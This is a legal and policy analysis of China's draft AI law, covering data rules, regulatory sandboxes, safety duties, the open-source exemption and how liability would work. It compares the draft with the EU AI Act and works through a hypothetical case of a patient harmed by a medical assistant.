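The National Data Administration, which is responsible for data policy, prefers that developers pay for data. Its draft opinions on data rules for AI, published on 26 November 2026 and open for comment until 6 December, would support companies that buy data or exchange models for it. If a contract did not state what the data was for, the buyer could train on it as long as it broke no law and infringed no one's rights. So copyright would still apply if the start-up bought the news archive on those terms. But if the seller turned out to have no right to sell the archive, the start-up could keep its interest in the finished model after meeting its legal liability. Xinhua counted twelve measures in the document, none of which gives developers a general right to use copyrighted works for free.

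### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while some of the usual rules are relaxed. Article 66 would create one under the name "supervision and management pilot". Departments would have to give participants "facilitation, incentives, or liability relief" on matters including entry conditions, risk assessment, audits and legal liability. Because of the word "or", a department could probably comply by speeding up an audit, even if it left every penalty in place.

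The relief could be valuable because Article 82 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or five percent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. But Article 66 leaves the conditions, scope, length and operating rules of the pilots to later decisions, so a firm couldn't tell from the law whether it qualified. Cheng wanted easier entry and help with testing costs for small companies, and Article 66 provides for neither.

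A bigger gap is that Article 66 refers only to "legal liabilities" and doesn't separate fines from compensation for people who get hurt. Suppose a hospital tests an AI tool for sorting emergency patients, and the tool sends home someone who is having a heart attack. Relieving the hospital of a fine would cost the state some money, but relieving it of compensation would leave the patient to bear the loss.

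Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, companies in a sandbox remain liable under EU and national law for damage to third parties. They avoid administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and terms and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. In the hospital example, the company would avoid the fine, but the patient could still claim compensation. One sentence in Article 66 of the Chinese draft could achieve the same. It would do little to discourage innovation, since insurance under the draft's Article 26 could cover the claims.

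The EU has since expanded its sandbox scheme through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the EU's AI Office may now set up a sandbox for the whole bloc, with priority for small and medium-sized firms. Cheng had also praised the EU for letting sandbox participants train, without users' consent, on personal data collected for other purposes. She did not mention that the Act allows this only for certain systems developed in the public interest and under strict safeguards.

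### What China has done without an AI law

Much of the support in the draft already exists as policy. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026) describes its AI provisions as supporting basic research while strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The legislature's spokesman also listed better AI infrastructure when he presented the proposed changes in October 2025, according to An's *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*. These provisions are about as general as Articles 10 and 15, so repeating them in an AI law would add little.

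The national plan for 2026 to 2030 addresses similar topics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) lists self-reliance in high-performance chips, computing infrastructure and data resources among the foundations for AI. The head of the state planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output a year by 2030. The projection is for the whole sector's output, not computing capacity, but it shows that ministries take AI seriously even without a statute.

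The National Data Administration also released a draft plan for industrial datasets in April 2026 and the final version on 8 June. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) describes the draft as a response to a growing data bottleneck, especially for robots and other AI that works in the physical world, so the shortage Cheng described had evidently persisted. The final plan has six lines of action, including better data labelling and more use of the data by industry, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026).

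In July the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library and nearly 100 research institutions unveiled the Aocang S&T Corpus, a national collection of scientific data for AI. China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) says the corpus covers all major disciplines. If developers outside the academy can use it easily, it may relieve the shortage of academic material more than Article 24 would.

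Even the copyright exception doesn't strictly need an AI law. The Copyright Law's list of permitted uses includes other cases set by statutes or administrative regulations, so the State Council could add training by regulation. The copyright agency's plan includes revising the law's implementing regulations and, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's report on the plan (2026), researching and drafting rules for generative AI. But the agency couldn't create the exception by itself.

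Trials could also start without an AI law. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for a sandbox model in March 2026. The legislature can authorise the State Council to suspend parts of a statute in chosen places for a limited time. This would be slower than using a standing power like Article 66, but lawmakers would have to decide which rules to suspend and for how long.

The case for a statute is stronger for the takeover power in Article 16. China's Legislation Law reserves the expropriation and requisition of private property for statutes, and putting a new operator in charge of a company's data centre comes close to requisition. A short amendment to an existing law could provide the power, though, and add the missing safeguards.

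A stronger argument for a dedicated law lies outside this chapter. Zhang Yi, a national political adviser whom Cao interviewed in 2026, wants a unified law partly because of gaps in liability, such as who should pay when a driverless car causes an accident.

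## Safety duties, the open-source exemption and liability

Under the scholars' draft, whether an injured person gets compensation often depends on whether a company carried out its safety duties. But the draft excludes free open-source AI, so the developers of some of China's most powerful models could be entirely exempt from those duties.

### General duties and critical AI

Articles 41 to 43 of Zhang and colleagues' draft require all developers and providers to check regularly for vulnerabilities, watch for attacks and keep logs. Before offering a product, they must assess its risks and whether their safeguards are adequate. A company can do this itself or hire an outside firm. It must repeat the assessment after any significant change and keep the report for at least three years, but it doesn't have to send the report to a regulator. It must report major incidents "promptly", under detailed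 rules that ministries would write later.

A small firm could probably cope with this, because Article 41 lets companies consider the cost of a safeguard as well as the size and likelihood of the risk. The assessment's weakness is that the draft doesn't specify what result should stop a release, although a company that found a serious problem and ignored it would probably breach its general duty to prevent incidents.

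Article 50 defines critical AI as AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". Other laws can add to the list. Under Articles 51 to 57, developers and providers of critical AI must have a dedicated safety team, a named person in charge and an emergency plan. They must assess risks at least once a year, report to the authorities, warn users about risks they find and make it practical for people to supervise the system. Providers must also register.

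These duties may come too late for a new foundation model. A provider has seven working days to register, counted from when officials notify it that its system is critical. A model that nobody has used yet may also fail the "scale of use" test, however capable it is. So the heavier duties might begin only after release, when the developer has lost its best chance to find a dangerous ability.

Article 77 partly fills this gap by requiring developers of general AI to make it safe through "value alignment" (training a model to act in line with human intentions and values) and other technical means. The draft defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields, which probably covers the models behind today's leading chatbots. Developers must also assess safety regularly, in light of the system's risks and capabilities, and report the results. But Article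 77 doesn't specify whose values count or how developers would show that a model is aligned with them.

The draft would give officials more guidance if it named particular dangers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), led by James Zhang of Tsinghua University, recommends requiring "frontier safety policies", in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities, tests for them and commits in advance to safeguards if a model has them. For example, a developer might promise to delay a release if the model gave a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The paper finds that China's existing rules mainly address content and security harms rather than catastrophes. It also cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Article 77 would at least get such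 results to a regulator, and ministries could add the missing thresholds without amending the law.

### What the draft does for open-source AI

Most models called open-source are more precisely "open-weight". The developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that others can run and modify the model, but often keeps the training data private. Article 19 provides for state support for open-source platforms, communities and projects, and encourages participants to settle responsibility by agreement. The provider of a foundation model is normally jointly liable if it knows, or should know, that a customer is using the model illegally and fails to act, but Article 90 exempts providers of open-source models from this rule. Article 95 contains a broader exclusion.

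Co-author Han Xuzhi explains the exemption in the 2024 symposium. He argues that people who release open-source models can hardly control what others later do with them, and that extra duties would damage an important part of the AI industry. Cheng Ying also wanted to exempt open-source models from liability, while Zhou Hui's Model AI Law would reduce or waive liability only under certain conditions.

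Han's argument is convincing about later use. If a lab publishes a model and a stranger adapts it for fraud, the lab has no account to close. But the lab does control what it tests before publication, which is the last point at which anyone can keep the weights private. The difficulty of controlling users is a reason to limit the lab's liability for their acts, but not a reason to excuse it from checking for dangerous abilities first.

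Read literally, Article 95 removes this duty too. The developer of a free open-source model large enough to count as critical AI would still be exempt from Articles 50 to 57 and Article 77. This is an inference from the wording, since neither Han nor Zhang discusses such a model in the symposium. Zhang proposes both the exemption and the critical AI rules in the essay, but doesn't say which should take precedence when they conflict.

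Article 90 gives some reason to doubt the literal reading, because open-source models wouldn't need special relief if they were already outside the law. The two articles might still be consistent if Article 90 is meant for open-source models that aren't free. This distinction has become more important since 2024, because Moonshot AI and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue from outside companies that run some of their open-weight models, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Such a model arguably isn't free, so its developer could have all the safety duties while a rival that charged nothing had none.

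The best defence of the exemption is that companies using the model still have legal duties. Han describes the exemption as covering the act of providing free open-source AI, so a company that builds a paid product on the model would still count as a provider. Courts already treat such companies as responsible. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a February 2025 case about a platform where users made images of the character Ultraman. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had a duty of care because it had adapted an open-source model for particular uses and earned money from the results.

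This defence works well for a medical assistant or an image service, where the public uses the model through a company. It fails if someone downloads a model and uses it privately to plan a cyberattack. The attacker would be committing a crime, but no provider would have assessed the risk beforehand. Even a careful company using the model in a medical product would have little reason to test whether it could help with weapons.

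The EU's AI Act limits its open-source exemptions differently. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, calls them very limited in scope and complains that the Act discourages open-source work in Europe. The Act makes concessions for open general-purpose models, but the most powerful ones, those with "systemic risk", still have safety duties. A similar exception in Article 95 would preserve the exemption for hobbyists and small labs.

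Chinese practice already exempts open-source releases from one requirement. In October 2025 Zhu Yue of Tongji University and colleagues, including researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba, published a paper in *Science* on China's AI rules. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), they found that a developer can put a model on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face without a regulatory filing, though a company that offers a public service may need to file. The paper credits this system with encouraging open innovation while containing risk, and calls for a consolidated AI law. DeepSeek and Alibaba benefit from the exemption, so their researchers' approval is weak evidence that it is safe. Article 95 would go further than this filing exemption, because exclusion from the whole law would also remove the duty to test.

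Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute, who co-wrote the paper, takes a more cautious position than Article 95. According to the newsletter China Policy, Fu wants lighter rules for open-source AI but would still classify it by risk and divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users. The newsletter also reports that China's internet regulator can already penalise hosts of open-source communities for failing to verify users or promptly remove problematic models.

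### The 2026 debate over open weights

The question became more urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. That month Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and some commentators took this as a promise that China would keep its best models open. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that the slogan dates from 2017 and can refer to software, data sets and chip designs as well as models. Webster adds that Xi asked for security and "controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance these with openness.

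Several scholars have proposed a middle course. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Developers of basic models would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and the state would generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. Huang Li wants a negative list barring the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities.

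Cheung and Wang list Zhang among the supporters of tiered regulation, citing an article on open-source AI that she wrote with He Jiaxin in 2025. This suggests she may now accept more control over open models than Article 95 allows. But the 2024 draft already graded other kinds of AI by risk, so her views may not have changed.

The government's motives seem mixed. The commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. Officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Such a rule would protect China's technology from rivals, which is *anquan* in the sense of security, but it would do less for safety, since a model that stayed inside China could still help a criminal there.

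There are good arguments against closing models now. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. Webster similarly notes that cyberattacks need skill and resources as well as a capable model. He adds that leading Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, so officials may expect to see new dangers in the United States first. But he also quotes a US–UK government analysis, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits, although its abilities were well behind those of the best American models.

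These arguments are stronger against a broad ban than against required testing. Officials can't use a six-month warning unless they know what the next Chinese model can do, and nobody can recall its weights once others have copied them. A duty to test large open models before release would cost developers little compared with training the models.

The draft could accommodate such a duty fairly easily. The obstacle is Article 95, which excludes free open-source models before ministries apply their risk grades. Limiting the exclusion to models that are neither critical AI nor general AI would solve most of the problem. Huang's ban would need further changes, because the draft contains no general power to block a release in advance. Article 49 only enforces licensing requirements that other laws create.

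### How the liability rules work

Under Article 85 of the draft, the provider of an ordinary AI product owes compensation if the product causes harm and the provider failed to carry out a duty under the law. The provider of critical AI is presumed to be at fault and must pay unless it proves otherwise. This difference matters because the company usually holds the test results and design records. Under Article 86, users are liable for harm they cause through their own fault, and a developer or provider that breached its duties bears a corresponding share.

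The safe harbour in Article 87 covers cases where a user does something wrong with an AI service. It wouldn't protect a provider whose own system made a mistake. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make humiliating fake pictures of a colleague. The colleague can send the provider her identity and initial evidence, and ask it to block the prompts or close the account. The provider must forward her notice to the user and act in time. If it doesn't, it shares liability for the additional harm. If it already knew, or should have known, about the misuse and did nothing, it is jointly liable with the user.

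Cheng defends such rules by arguing that service providers often have little technical control over the models they use. That is a fair reason not to blame them for everything, but it is hard to reconcile with the open-source exemption, because if the releaser of a faulty model is not liable, more of the cost falls on the provider that built a product with it.

Article 88 preserves product liability, which lets an injured person claim compensation from the producer or seller of a defective AI product. If the provider is also the producer and seller, the injured person can choose between a product liability claim and one under the draft's own rules. Article 89 adds punitive damages in serious cases where someone knew of a significant safety risk and didn't take the necessary measures, but it gives no formula for the amount. The draft sets no damages cap of its own. It applies caps from other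 laws, except when the developer or provider of critical AI acted with intent or gross negligence.

### A clinic, a free model and an injured patient

Suppose a lab releases a free open-source model. A company with a yearly turnover of RMB 2 billion adapts it into a medical assistant and sells the service to a clinic. The assistant fails to warn a doctor that a new drug is dangerous for a patient on blood thinners. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient suffers internal bleeding and loses RMB 600,000 in medical costs and income.

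| Party | When it owes the patient compensation | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Probably never under the draft, because of Articles 90 and 95 | The patient would have to rely on other laws |
| The company, if the assistant is ordinary AI | It breached a duty and the assistant caused the harm | The patient proves the harm, the cause and the breach |
| The company, if the assistant is critical AI | The assistant caused the harm and the company can't show that it wasn't at fault | The patient proves the harm and the cause; the company proves that it wasn't at fault |
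| The clinic | It was at fault in using the assistant | The patient proves the clinic's fault |

The table is based on the usual rule that claimants prove their case, which the draft changes only for critical AI. The patient would therefore want the assistant to count as critical. It seems to qualify, since a medical error can be fatal. But officials are supposed to identify critical AI and announce the results, and the draft doesn't say whether a court could treat the assistant as critical if officials had missed it. A sentence letting courts decide would prevent such an oversight from weakening the patient's claim.

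If the assistant is ordinary AI, the patient has to find a breach by the company, such as switching to a new version of the model without repeating the risk assessment. The patient would also have to show that the breach was connected to the missed warning. The clinic may be easier to hold liable, because Article 72 says that medical staff may use AI decisions only as a reference. A doctor who accepted the assistant's answer without checking for a well-known interaction would probably be at fault.

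If a court held the company 70 percent responsible and the clinic 30 percent, they would owe RMB 420,000 and RMB 180,000. Any insurer covering them would pay first. The company might also owe punitive damages if other clinics had warned it about the same failure and it had kept selling the assistant unchanged.

The patient could still lose if neither the company nor the clinic had done anything wrong. Product liability might help, because Chinese law makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. But Article 88 refers to a defective AI "product", and the company could argue that it sold a service. If the company had to pay for a flaw in the free model, Article 95 would probably stop it from using Article 88 to recover the money from the lab.

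Injuring a patient isn't in itself a violation of the draft, so regulators could penalize the company only if they found that it had breached a duty. Under Article 82, they would normally order it to correct the problem, warn it and confiscate any illegal income. They could fine it up to RMB 1 million if it refused to comply.

The draft caps fines in serious cases at RMB 50 million or five percent of the previous year's turnover, but doesn't specify which limit prevails when they differ. The two are equal at a turnover of RMB 1 billion. For a company with a turnover of RMB 2 billion, five percent is RMB 100 million. Regulators would probably treat that as the limit, because China's Personal Information Protection Law uses the same formula, and in 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about RMB 8 billion in a case based partly on that law. For a start-up with a turnover of RMB 200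 million, five percent is only RMB 10 million, and it is unclear whether regulators could still impose a fine of up to RMB 50 million. Adding "whichever is higher" or "whichever is lower" would settle both cases.

Article 93, the compliance exemption, could reduce or remove the company's fine. To qualify, the company would need to have put a compliance system into practice, cooperate with the investigation, correct the problem and accept the penalty. A second paragraph allows lighter criminal penalties, or none, for developers and providers that also admit guilt. This gives companies a reason to keep good records and disclose mistakes early. But neither paragraph excludes cases involving deaths or deliberate wrongdoing, so much would depend on how strictly officials judged whether a compliance system was effective.

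The exemption covers only penalties, unlike the vaguer liability relief for supervised trials, so the company would still owe the patient the RMB 420,000.
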